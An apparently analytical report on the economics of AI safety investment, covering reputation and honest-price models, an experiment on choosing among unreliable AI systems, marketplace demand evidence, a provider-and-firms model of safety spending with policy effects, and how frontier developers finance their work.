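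### The price that keeps a seller honest

Akerlof's buyers and sellers meet once, while customers of an AI developer usually come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the hope of repeat business is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a seller that cheats one customer loses all future sales of the better product. Even this threat fails if competition pushes the price down to the cost of high quality. An honest seller then makes no profit, so it loses nothing if it cheats once and its customers leave.

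The price that does keep a seller honest follows from comparing two streams of income. Call the price p, the cost of a careful model cH, the cost of a careless one cL, and the interest rate per period r. An honest developer earns p − cH on each sale, now and in every later period. In today's money that is worth (p − cH)(1 + r)/r. A developer that cheats earns p − cL for one period and nothing afterward. Honesty pays at least as well if

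(p − cH)(1 + r)/r ≥ p − cL

which rearranges to

p ≥ cH + r(cH − cL)

Suppose a safe model costs $3 to supply, an unsafe one costs $2, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The lowest price at which a seller gains nothing by cheating is then $3.10. At that price, a seller who passes off an unsafe model as safe earns $1.10 once, while an honest seller earns 10 cents per period forever, starting now, which is also worth $1.10.

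*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) found that this premium also repays sellers for building a reputation. A new developer that nobody trusts yet can charge only $2, so a careful one loses $1 on each sale in its first period. The 10 cents it earns in each later period is worth exactly the dollar it lost, so the premium does not give developers excess profits over their lifetimes.

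If customers take longer to find out, a cheating developer collects the high price for longer. When discovery takes T periods, (1 + r)^T − 1 replaces r in the formula:

p ≥ cH + ((1 + r)^T − 1)(cH − cL)

The same condition can be written as a price of cL + (cH − cL)(1 + r)^T. The developer's margin over the cost of a careless model has to match the money it would save by skimping, plus the interest on that money until customers notice.

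| Periods until discovery | Honest price | Possible if the price cannot exceed $3.50? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.10 | Yes |
| 2 | $3.21 | Yes |
| 4 | $3.46 | Yes |
| 5 | $3.61 | No |
| 10 | $4.59 | No |

The last column adds the price floor set by commodity models, which sell for $2. Customers value safety at $1.50, so a careful developer can charge at most $3.50. Customers can trust it to stay careful if they would discover a cut in safety work within four periods, but not if it would take five. If a period is a year, this market can support safety work whose absence customers would notice within four years. It cannot support work against dangers that take longer to appear, even though customers would pay more than that work costs.

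Customers often discover a product's true quality only by chance. Shapiro's working paper also covers this case, replacing r in the original formula with r/d, where d is the chance that customers notice the true quality in any period. The honest price is $3.50 if that chance is one in five and $13 if it is one in a hundred, as it might be for a safeguard against a very rare disaster.

Other obstacles raise the honest price further. Klein and Leffler note that a seller gains more from cheating if customers share information poorly or forget, or if new customers keep arriving who don't know its past. A developer may also discount the future by more than 10 percent per period, because it is short of cash or expects a better model to take its customers anyway. At 30 percent, the honest price is $3.30 if discovery takes one period and $3.69 if it takes two, so this developer would stay honest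 only if discovery took one period.

The economist Perri and a co-author point out that buyers also need to know a firm's production costs to judge whether its profit is large enough to keep it honest. Customers of an AI developer can see its list prices but not how much of each dollar goes to chips, research or safety, so a high price could mean that a model is expensive to run rather than that the developer's profit is large.

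### When a lower price floor matters

It might seem that a lower price floor must make honesty harder, but the example shows that this depends on why the floor falls. If better chips cut the cost of running every model by $1, the most a careful developer can charge drops from $3.50 to $2.50, and the honest price drops by $1 too. The developer can stay honest as long as

customers' value for safety ≥ cost of safety × (1 + r)^T

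and the price of the commodity model does not appear in this condition.

Improvements in the quality of cheap models can do more damage. Suppose the careful developer's model is also more capable than the commodity models, and customers value that lead at another $1. The developer can now charge up to $4.50. If customers would leave it completely after discovering a cut in safety, it could also lose its earnings from capability, so it would stay honest even if discovery took nine periods. Profits from a visible lead in capability can therefore support safety that customers cannot see. When the commodity models catch up, the limit on discovery time goes back to four periods.

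But customers may react less strongly. If they keep using the more capable model and insist only on paying $1.50 less, the developer keeps its earnings from capability after the discovery. It risks only the extra it charged for safety, so the limit is four periods with or without the capability lead. A premium developer whose customers cannot easily do without its model may have high profits but little reason to be careful about hidden risks.

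The companies that host commodity models have even less at stake. In Klein and Leffler's account, a seller can lose whatever it earns above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. Even a developer that makes no profit overall would lose the margin that pays for training its model if customers left. A host has no training to pay for and can usually find another use for its chips. Their argument also assumes that buyers know which company served them. A customer who automatically sends every request to the cheapest host may not know, so no single host gains much from a good reputation.

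The premium a developer must charge to be trusted also depends on its size. The $10 million yearly safety program described earlier cost the smaller developer 71 cents per million tokens. If customers took five years to notice that the program had stopped, that developer would need to charge $1.15 per million tokens above the cost of a careless model to be trusted. A developer with a hundred times the volume would need to charge just over a cent above that cost. This puts small developers in the middle tier in a weak position. They also have a harder time building a reputation, since with a five-year delay a newcomer would have to pay for safety for five years before anyone paid extra for it.

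Orosel and Zauner study goods that buyers can judge only after using them. They describe many markets where quality is generally low and high quality is either missing or extremely expensive. One of their examples is fruit and vegetables, which shops often sell as either ordinary or organic. A similar gap could open between commodity models and a few expensive ones from large, established developers.

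Cheaper safety methods give every developer less reason to secretly drop them. On a model that costs $2 to run, Anthropic's first classifiers would have added about 47 cents, and the newer ones add about 2 cents. If buyers take five periods to notice that a developer has stopped running the classifiers, the margin it needs to earn before buyers can trust it to keep running them falls from 76 cents to 3 cents.

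### Does competition strengthen reputations or destroy them?

Anyone can see the price of an AI model to a fraction of a cent, but information about its safety is vague. *Monopolistic Competition When Price and Quality are Imperfectly Observable* (Dranove and Satterthwaite, 1992) studies buyers who search among sellers and see both price and quality imprecisely. In the model, clearer information about prices can leave buyers worse off if quality stays just as hard to judge, because price competition can become so intense relative to quality competition that firms choose far too little quality.

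Easier price comparison can make a safety improvement unprofitable. Suppose the improvement costs $100,000 and would attract customers who buy 50,000 units. At a margin of $3 per unit, it would bring in $150,000. If easier price comparison cuts the margin to $1.50, it would bring in only $75,000, and the developer would drop it. Dranove and Satterthwaite present this as a possible outcome, not a general rule, since better price information can also make buyers better off.

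Economists also disagree about whether the honest price can survive when rivals are free to undercut it. Allen (1984) argued that no firm would cut its price, because buyers would expect a firm that did so to skimp on quality and would refuse its products. Shapiro made a similar assumption about new firms. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, objected that rational buyers would often buy at the lower price. Skimping saves a firm the same amount per customer whatever it charges today, so whether it stays honest depends on the profits it expects later.

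Suppose a developer with 100 customers charges the honest price of $3.10 and makes $10 per period. It lowers its price to $3.05 for one period and gains 20 customers, who stay when the price goes back up. The developer makes $4 less than usual during the discount and $2 more in every later period. Those later gains are worth $20 today, so the discount is profitable. The new customers can also trust the offer, because cheating all 120 customers would bring in $126 once, and staying honest is worth the same amount, $6 now plus $120 in later profits.

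But every rival can do the same. If they all keep offering discounts, no developer can expect to charge $3.10 later, and they lose the future profits that gave them a reason to stay honest. Kranton proved that reliable high quality is then impossible unless something restrains price competition. She suggests that guilds and professional associations, which often limited competition as well as setting standards, may have restrained it.

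Kranton's result holds only if a discount wins enough customers who stay, without making a firm's sales less steady. If the 20 new customers left after one period, honesty would be worth $106 and cheating $126, so customers would be right to distrust the offer. The conditions seem most likely to hold for businesses that build a product around one AI model and are slow to change it. Customers who switch constantly give developers less reason to offer temporary discounts, but they also make sales less steady, and a developer is most tempted to cheat when it has unusually many customers. In Kranton's formula, a developer whose peak sales are twice its average needs twice the premium to stay honest, or 20 cents instead of 10 in the example.

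Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In his model, customers see only whether a product worked well for them, which depends partly on luck. A monopolist with a long record of success can slack off, because customers will blame an occasional failure on bad luck and keep paying. Competition prevents this because customers compare a firm with its rivals and, in the main case Hörner analyzes, leave after one disappointment. Good firms therefore keep trying, although bad luck puts some out of business.

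Price cuts do not destroy reputations in Hörner's model, because buyers take an unexpectedly low price as a sign that a firm will stop trying. This is close to the assumption that Kranton rejected. Hörner defends it by pointing out that prices are already as low as they can be without making good firms slack off. Firms still have to earn a premium in the end. If a careful firm gives good results with probability α, a careless one does so with probability β, and being careful costs c, the premium of a long-established firm is

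c × r × α/(α − β)

Suppose care costs $1 and the interest rate is 10 percent. If a careful developer satisfies a customer in 95 percent of periods and a careless one in 50 percent, as could be the case for writing code, the premium is 21 cents. In the earlier example, the price floor leaves a careful developer 50 cents above cost, which easily covers that premium. If the probabilities are instead 99.9 and 99 percent, as they might be for a rare security failure, the premium is $11.10.

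Hörner's argument is convincing for faults that customers notice quickly, such as deleted files, and it is stronger for AI models because switching between them is easy. It offers little reassurance about rare dangers. Hörner warns that his result does not hold when switching is costly, and that when customers are poorly informed and quality is costly and hard to control, "competition per se is unlikely to make a difference." He and Kranton also assume that customers care about what they discover. If the harm falls on other people, customers may learn about it at once and still not leave.

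### An experiment with unreliable AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose between AI systems of uneven reliability. They recruited 330 people online, and each made ten decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and "lemons" only 15 percent. Participants earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each correct answer.

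Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants did not know how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw a partial label that gave each system's test accuracy, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. One group, with nine lemons, saw a full label that also rated the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good one.

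Without labels, people used AI too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when they were common. Even 30 rounds of immediate feedback hardly improved their estimates of how common lemons were.

Partial labels did not significantly change how often people used AI, but did change which systems people chose. When six of the ten systems were lemons, a system picked at random would be right 45 percent of the time, less than the 55 percent the researchers expected of people working alone. Six systems had a high score, and four of those were good, so picking among those six raised the figure to 65 percent. Partial labels added about 36 coins per ten decisions when there were three lemons and 24 when there were six. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with a high score were bad, and the gain of 8 coins was too small to distinguish from chance.

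Compared with no label, the full label increased use and raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, and people almost always avoided the lemons. Yet they handed over only 58 percent of their decisions, although they could see which system was right 90 percent of the time. Their reluctance cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment. A developer that proves its model is better may therefore still win fewer customers than the evidence justifies.

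The experiment tested accuracy, not safety, and in some ways participants faced an easier problem than real buyers do. They found out immediately whether each answer was right, and the lemons did far worse than guessing. On the other hand, the set of systems changed after every decision, so participants could not gain experience with any one seller, and sellers could not build reputations. Prices were fixed, so the results cannot show how sellers would respond to labels. Erlei and colleagues suggest that if good systems and lemons differed in safety, people might underestimate the risks even with full information. The accuracy label helped because good systems never had low scores, so people could safely rule out any system with one. A safety label would be equally useful only if carefully developed models reliably passed its tests and most carelessly developed ones failed.

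## Will businesses that build on AI models pay for safety?

A business that builds on an AI model can lose money when the model makes a harmful mistake, so it has a reason to pay for a safer one. Nobody seems to have measured how much businesses would pay. Studies of AI purchases show that many customers pay far more than the lowest price for something that tests of ability don't measure. That could be safety, but it could just as easily be reputation, privacy or habit. In the most detailed economic model of the question, a cheap alternative reduces what an AI developer earns from its customers but not how much safety work it does, as long as the customers stay and the developer can still cover its costs. Customers who switch to a cheap open-weight model have to do all the safety work themselves, and sometimes less gets done in total.

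### How buyers respond to prices

Most of the evidence comes from the OpenRouter marketplace. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the marketplace, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They plotted each model's use against its average price and found almost no relationship. A 10 percent lower price went with only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers ran around 45 percent more text through it. IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro was cheaper than both, but each of them was used thousands of times as much.

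Aubakirova and colleagues infer that demand responds weakly to price, but a comparison across models cannot really show this. Better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which hides the effect of price. Many customers might have left if Anthropic had doubled the price of Sonnet 4, and the chart does not show whether they would have.

The records are more useful for showing which models people use for which tasks. Open-weight models handled about 30 percent of the text by late 2025, and more than half of their use was roleplay and storytelling. Programming and technology made up over 80 percent of Claude use. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that customers choose closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of less valuable work. If so, the customers with the most to lose from a bad answer may already be paying premium prices.

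But customers do not always pay more for AI when mistakes could be more expensive. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization, which helps websites rank higher in search results, and only $0.16 for legal work, where mistakes can be very expensive. OpenRouter mainly serves app developers and start-ups, and large law firms may buy their AI elsewhere, so the legal figure is weak evidence of what lawyers in general pay.

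Demirer and colleagues also found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores on ability tests. Yet open models' share of use was only about 25 percent in January 2025, rose to 45 percent in August and fell back to 25 percent by December. The researchers suggest that the tests may miss important differences in ability, or that buyers may value open models less because of weaker reputations, privacy concerns or poorer customer support. Safety could be part of any of these explanations. In a 2026 article with the same main title, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still put the discount at about 90 percent.

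To estimate the effect of price itself, Demirer and colleagues looked at companies that host the same open model. These hosts all offer the same model quality, so differences in price are easier to interpret. Their preferred estimate of the elasticity was −1.11, meaning that a host that raised its price by 1 percent lost about 1.1 percent of its usage. A simpler estimate that ignored differences between models was −0.55, and one that allowed for them was −1.08. None of these estimates measures how many customers would leave a closed model for an open one.

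If customers respond this weakly to price, hosts could pay for some safeguards. A host that passed on the 1 percent cost of Anthropic's newer classifiers would lose about 1 percent of its use, while passing on the 24 percent cost of the first version would lose it about 21 percent. These estimates are probably too low. At an elasticity of −1.11, a host could maximize its profit by charging about ten times its running cost, which seems unlikely in a market where hosts keep undercutting one another. The elasticity also measures reactions to daily price changes, and customers may react much more over several months. Finally, OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, so part of the measured response comes from its routing rules.

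Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied switching around three model releases early that year. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta did not visibly change. Claude 3.7 kept its customers even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input and scored higher on a coding test (72.9 percent against 60.4). Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, seemed to attract new use without taking much from existing models. Fradkin could not tell whether Claude's customers stayed for a quality the test didn't measure, for the brand, or because their coding tools worked better with Claude.

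Most businesses also rely on one model at a time. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that in a given month more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others ran over 90 percent of their work through one. This reliance gives a developer some protection from cheap rivals. All three studies describe 2025, though, and cheap models have gained ground since.

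### Has anyone put a price on safety?

The closest evidence comes from internet-connected devices, such as smart speakers and cameras. As with AI models, shoppers cannot easily see how secure these devices are. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* reports an online study that gave 180 participants an incentive to choose as they would with their own money. In one choice, described in Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), participants could take a $15 coupon for a speaker with automatic security updates or a $35 coupon for one with none, so anyone who chose the safer speaker gave up $20. People were willing to pay up to 50 percent more for devices with reassuring labels than for those with no label.

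*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* compared what people would pay for security and for other product features. They would generally pay most for premium functions, but with two of the labels tested, they would pay as much for security as for functionality. If AI customers would likewise pay as much for safety as for capability, and both cost the same to improve, the ratio w from the earlier formula would be close to one. Safety would then be worth improving whenever a lead in it lasted longer than a lead in capability.

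The smart speaker results are weak evidence that businesses will pay for safer AI models. The participants were consumers, and the labels described security that protected their own homes and data. A business buying an AI model has no comparable label, and much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people.

Studies of AI itself have asked different questions. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, ran a choice experiment with 1,989 Americans and found that privacy affected which AI services they wanted. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used a similar method to study which ethical principles matter most to users. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents in different parts of life. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for medicine and physical health, and $2 for mental health. People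 who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but trust had no clear effect on the amount. If safety affects demand the way trust does, a safer product would attract more customers, but they would not pay much more for it.

No published study appears to measure what businesses would pay for a safer AI model, so the best available account of their incentives is theoretical.

### How a customer's accidents give a developer a reason to invest

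*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one AI developer, the provider, sells an AI model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the main version of the analysis, the provider pays nothing for such accidents, but it can charge more if its AI model causes fewer of them.

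Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and competition sets their prices.

Tsoy treats safety work as extra training on relevant data. A firm's cost of producing one unit, including the cost of accidents, is

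a + b/(safety level)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β describes how quickly those costs fall. Doubling the safety level halves them if β is 1 and reduces them by 29 percent if β is 0.5. Tsoy chose this form because errors in AI models tend to fall in a similar way as training data grows.

The safety level combines the work of both sides:

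safety level = k + n^ρ

The firm adds k batches of its own data and the provider adds n. The provider's total counts the safety of the original model as one batch. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data helps a travel agency less than data from its own customers. But the provider's work helps every firm that uses the model, while a firm's own work helps only that firm.

In an illustrative example, ten firms use the model, β is 1, and ρ is one half, so 25 batches from the provider are worth five of a firm's own. A batch costs the provider $1,000 and a firm $2,000. Accidents reduce each firm's profit by $200,000 divided by its safety level. A firm's profit is then highest at a safety level of 10, where accidents cost it $20,000. The tenth batch saves about $2,200, more than its $2,000 cost, but an eleventh would save only about $1,800.

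If the provider supplies the equivalent of five batches, each firm adds five more, and if it supplies eight, each firm adds two. Up to 10 batches, the provider's work therefore replaces the firms' work and leaves their products as safe as before. Their products become safer only if the provider supplies more than 10.

### Why firms do more than suits the industry and the provider may do less

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose the ten firms sell fairly similar products, with Tsoy's measure of similarity at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When one firm gains $4 from fewer accidents, its rivals together lose $3, so the industry gains only $1. Competition therefore leads each firm to choose a safety level of 10, rather than the 5 that would maximize their joint profit.

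Tsoy finds that competing firms always choose at least the level of safety that maximizes industry profit. In the example, they also slightly exceed the level that is best for firms and consumers together, which is about 9.7. That figure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers, so the firms are not necessarily too careful.

This result compares competing firms with the same firms acting together, so it does not mean that adding competitors makes products safer. With more firms in the same market, each sells less and has less to gain from reducing its accident costs. At the same similarity of 0.5, going from two firms to five lowers the safety level each firm chooses by about 17 percent, unless the provider makes up the difference.

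The provider has a different problem, because it pays for its safety work before it agrees on fees with the firms. Tsoy assumes that each firm then bargains separately with the provider and that the two split the gains from the deal. If they have equal bargaining power, the provider pays the whole cost of an improvement but gets half of its value.

In the example, the provider chooses 25 batches. If it supplied 100, the firms would not need to add any data, and together they would save $100,000. The extra 75 batches would cost $75,000, so the industry would gain $25,000 with products just as safe. But the provider would recover only $50,000 through higher fees, so it stops at 25. The firms would gain by jointly paying for the extra work, but because they bargain separately, none of them has a reason to offer.

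Underinvestment is certain only when the firms still do some safety work themselves. When the provider does all of it, a firm's wish to beat its rivals also raises the fee it will pay for a safer model, and the provider may invest more than is best for the industry. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when firms pay a flat subscription, as the example assumes, than when they pay by the token. A per-token charge raises a firm's cost on every sale, putting it at a disadvantage against rivals, so the firm resists it harder. In the example, charging by the token would reduce the provider's supply from 25 batches to about 17.

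### Minimum levels, fines and subsidies

The effect of a policy depends on who does the safety work. With forty firms, each with as much at stake as those in the example, the provider would supply about 159 batches of safety work, giving a safety level of 12.6, and the firms would add nothing.

| Policy | If firms do part of the safety work | If the provider does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level for finished products | Raises safety if set above the current level | Raises safety if set above the current level |
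| Minimum level for the provider's model | Shifts work to the provider, and raises safety only if the provider must exceed the firms' own target | Raises safety if set above the current level |
| Higher fines for accidents | Raises safety | Raises safety |
| Subsidy to firms | Raises safety | No effect unless large enough for firms to start investing |
| Subsidy to the provider | Shifts work to the provider, and raises safety only if large | Raises safety |

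If a regulator required the provider in the ten-firm example to supply 64 batches instead of 25, the firms would cut their own work from five batches to two, and the safety level would stay at 10. The rule would still save money, because the provider can do the work once for everyone. To make the products safer, the regulator would have to require more than 100 batches or set a minimum safety level for the finished products.

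Fines that doubled the cost of accidents would raise the safety level from 10 to about 14. A subsidy that paid half of the firms' safety costs would have the same effect. If the regulator instead paid half of the provider's safety costs, the provider would take over all the safety work, but the level would remain 10.

In this model, minimum safety levels and fines don't reduce total safety, whereas in an earlier model by Laufer and co-authors, weak regulation can reduce it. But strict rules reduce profits, so firms may decide not to use AI, or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid this, though taxpayers have to fund them. Tsoy assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce its rules perfectly, which would be hard for the rare failures that even customers seldom notice.

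Making the provider legally responsible for accidents might improve safety less than expected. If the law only moved part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match, and safety would not change. New liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety work, but it also makes the business less profitable, so the firms sell less and have less to protect. Tsoy finds that the first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

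### What a cheap open-weight model changes

In the main version of the model, a firm that rejects the provider's offer has to work without AI. In an appendix, the firm can use a free open-weight model instead. This strengthens its position when it bargains over the fee, but Tsoy finds that the provider still invests the same amount in safety.

Suppose using AI is worth $200,000 to each of the ten firms, before accidents and safety work. With the provider's model, accidents cost a firm $20,000 and its own five batches of safety work cost $10,000, so it gains $170,000 compared with using no AI. The firm splits this gain evenly with the provider by paying a fee of $85,000 above running costs.

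Now suppose an equally capable open model appears, with no safety training beyond its starting level. A firm that used it would have to add nine batches of its own instead of five, which would cost an extra $8,000. Saving that $8,000 is now the only advantage of the provider's model, and the fee is half of it, or $4,000.

| | No open model | Open model available |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's safety work | 25 batches | 25 batches |
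| Safety level of each product | 10 | 10 |
| Fee per firm, above running costs | $85,000 | $4,000 |
| Provider's profit after safety costs | $826,000 | $16,000 |

The provider keeps investing because each extra batch still saves the firms as much as before, and the provider still receives half of that saving. As in the earlier worked example, a cheap rival takes away earnings that do not depend on the next improvement. Here the provider earns money only from safety, because the open model matches it in everything else.

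Customers who actually switch lose the benefit of the provider's safety work and have to replace it themselves. In the ten-firm example, each firm replaces it in full, so its product stays at a safety level of 10, but its spending on safety work rises from $10,000 to $18,000. With forty firms, the provider's work had raised the level to 12.6. A firm that switched would stop at 10, because going further would cost it more than it saved, and its accident costs would be about a quarter higher. Tsoy concludes that total safety is generally lower when firms adopt the open model. More exactly, it falls if the provider had been doing all the safety work and otherwise stays the same.

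Switching can also affect customers who stay, which the appendix does not discuss. The provider's return on safety depends on how many firms pay for it. If twenty of the forty firms left, the provider would cut its safety work from 159 batches to 100, and the safety level would fall to 10 for the remaining twenty. A cheap model can therefore reduce safety for everyone if it takes half the market, though it leaves safety unchanged if customers only use it to bargain.

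These results assume that the open model's developer did no safety training. If it did, firms that switched would have less work to do. The results also assume that the provider's improvements do not carry over to the open model. If half of every gain in safety carried over, through distillation or published methods, the provider could charge for only the other half. In the ten-firm example, the provider would cut its work from 25 batches to about six, and the firms would have to make up the difference.

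### Can the provider stay in business?

Tsoy's provider has no costs apart from running the model and making it safer. A real developer also has to pay for training, which the example's profit of $826,000 could easily cover. With an open model available, the provider would go out of business if training cost more than $16,000. A capability lead would help, because the provider could raise its fee by half of the lead's value. Without a lead, the result that safety investment stays the same applies only to a provider that could not stay in business once it had to pay for training.

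Regulation could make this worse. A rule requiring the provider to supply 100 batches would reduce its profit by $25,000. Without an open model, that would be a small share of its profit. With one, the provider would lose money and leave the market, unless the rule also applied to the open model.

The appendix also considers other sellers. If several providers offer similar models and customers can switch freely, competition drives their profits to zero until only one is left. Tsoy therefore assumes that switching is difficult, for example because a firm has built software around one model or because a rival lacks spare computing capacity. The evidence that switching is difficult is mixed. In the Azure data, firms concentrate on one model, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the early users of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active after five months.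 But marketplaces like OpenRouter let customers change models easily. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that developers usually stayed in that group for only a few months.

A rival that has not yet entered the market is less of a threat. In Tsoy's version, it would have to recover the whole cost of its safety work from the one firm it was trying to win, while the existing provider spreads that cost over all its customers. With equal bargaining power and subscription fees, the provider stays profitable as long as it has more than two customers. An open-weight model removes this protection because its developer has already paid for the training and charges firms nothing.

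### Which kinds of safety the model covers

Tsoy assumes that AI changes firms' costs too little to drive any of them out of the market. This assumption may hold for travel agencies that add a chatbot, but not for companies whose whole product depends on a model, or for industries where AI gives one firm a large advantage. An appendix covers what could happen when firms do leave the market. If some firms fail because AI helps their rivals more, the same formulas hold for the remaining firms, but the provider has fewer customers to share the cost of its safety work. If a firm can drive rivals out only once its safety investment passes some threshold, it may invest right at that threshold or follow the usual formula. Firms that leave the market invest nothing.

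The firms must also know how safe the provider's model is before they agree on a fee. Otherwise the provider could skip the safety work and charge the same price. Businesses are better placed than individuals to judge this. A company that handles a million requests a day would see a once-in-a-million failure about once a day. Large customers could therefore reward safety improvements that smaller ones cannot detect, at least for failures that happen in ordinary use.

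Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. This matters because the firms in Tsoy's economic model pay for safety only to reduce their own losses. A travel agency loses business when its chatbot misleads a customer, but it may lose nothing when the same AI model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Even a legally responsible firm could lose no more than it owned, so its incentive to prevent a disaster would stop growing once the damage was large enough to bankrupt it.

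## Does a thinner profit margin leave less money and time for safety?

Low margins could reduce safety spending by lowering the return on it, because a developer earns less from each customer that safety attracts. They could also leave a developer without the money or time for safety work it wants to do. The leading developers are not short of money in late 2026, because investors have given them far more than they have earned. But those investors expect large profits later, and cheap models could make them doubt that the profits will come. Time is probably the tighter limit, since a developer that delays a release to finish safety work loses part of its lead.

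### When a developer needs profits to pay for safety

A developer that can raise money from investors doesn't need current profits to pay for safety work that will earn back its cost. Suppose a testing program costs $50 million and will bring in $60 million from customers a year later. An investor who wants a 10 percent return should be willing to fund it, whether the developer's margin last year was 50 percent or zero.

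Now suppose the $50 million program brings in only $20 million but prevents $500 million of harm to third parties. Investors who care only about their return won't pay for it. The developer has to cover the $30 million shortfall from profits or from investors who give it some freedom over how it spends their money. A shortage of cash therefore mainly threatens safety work that protects third parties or that buyers cannot see.

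The newsletter Memorandum makes a broader version of the financing argument about Anthropic, saying that a lab that stops paying for new computing capacity falls behind, loses customers and staff, and eventually cannot do the safety work it cares about. On this view, revenue supports safety mostly by keeping a careful developer in the market.

### How the leading developers pay their bills

The largest developers have relied mostly on investors' money. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. It was still raising money in November, at a valuation of $1.25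 trillion.

Anthropic has moved from losses to profits. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 11 percent of its $16.8 billion revenue. Mowshowitz adds that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In November, Anthropic (2026) offered the public 956 million new shares at $83 each, to raise another $79 billion before costs.

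With that much cash, a thin margin doesn't have to limit a safety budget. A program costing $1 billion a year would take less than 1 percent of Anthropic's $131 billion. But much of that money is already committed. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80 percent of it even if it doesn't use the capacity. That 80 percent averages about $41 billion a year, so the $131 billion would cover just over three years of payments. If a price war cut Anthropic's revenue, it would still owe this money, and it could cancel a safety program more easily than a signed contract.

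A developer with plenty of money may still break its promises. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion and dropped it at a valuation of $380 billion. Lack of cash probably doesn't explain the change, but competition could, because a safety commitment can slow a developer down even when it is well funded.

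### What investors expect in return

Investors who fund losses are betting on later profits, so a developer's budget today depends partly on the margins they expect in the distant future. Peterson calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their valuations of spring 2026, which were $852 billion and $965 billion. The answer depends heavily on the cash margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment. These are the figures for investors who want a return of 15 percent a year:

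| Cash margin in year ten | Revenue OpenAI needs | Revenue Anthropic needs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 25 percent | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |

By Peterson's formula, if OpenAI's revenue grew to $797 billion but its margin reached only 25 percent, the company would be worth about $520 billion today instead of $852 billion. In Peterson's main case, which uses the 25 percent margin, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after year ten. Cheap models could therefore reduce a developer's budget without reducing this year's profit, if they led investors to expect thin margins in the late 2030s.

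thomaaaskirk argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that profit margins will be thin if progress slows, because distilled and open models will then catch up. Big Technology expects that margins on models could fall sharply with six or more frontier developers instead of two or three, though the products that Anthropic and OpenAI build on their models are also lucrative.

### How markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

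Share prices give some idea of whether investors take this threat seriously. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares price changes around the releases of two Chinese models, from January 24 to 27, 2025, and from July 15 to 17, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares on either occasion, so for 2026 Taboga uses cryptocurrency-exchange futures on their expected share prices.

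| | After DeepSeek R1 | Around Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |

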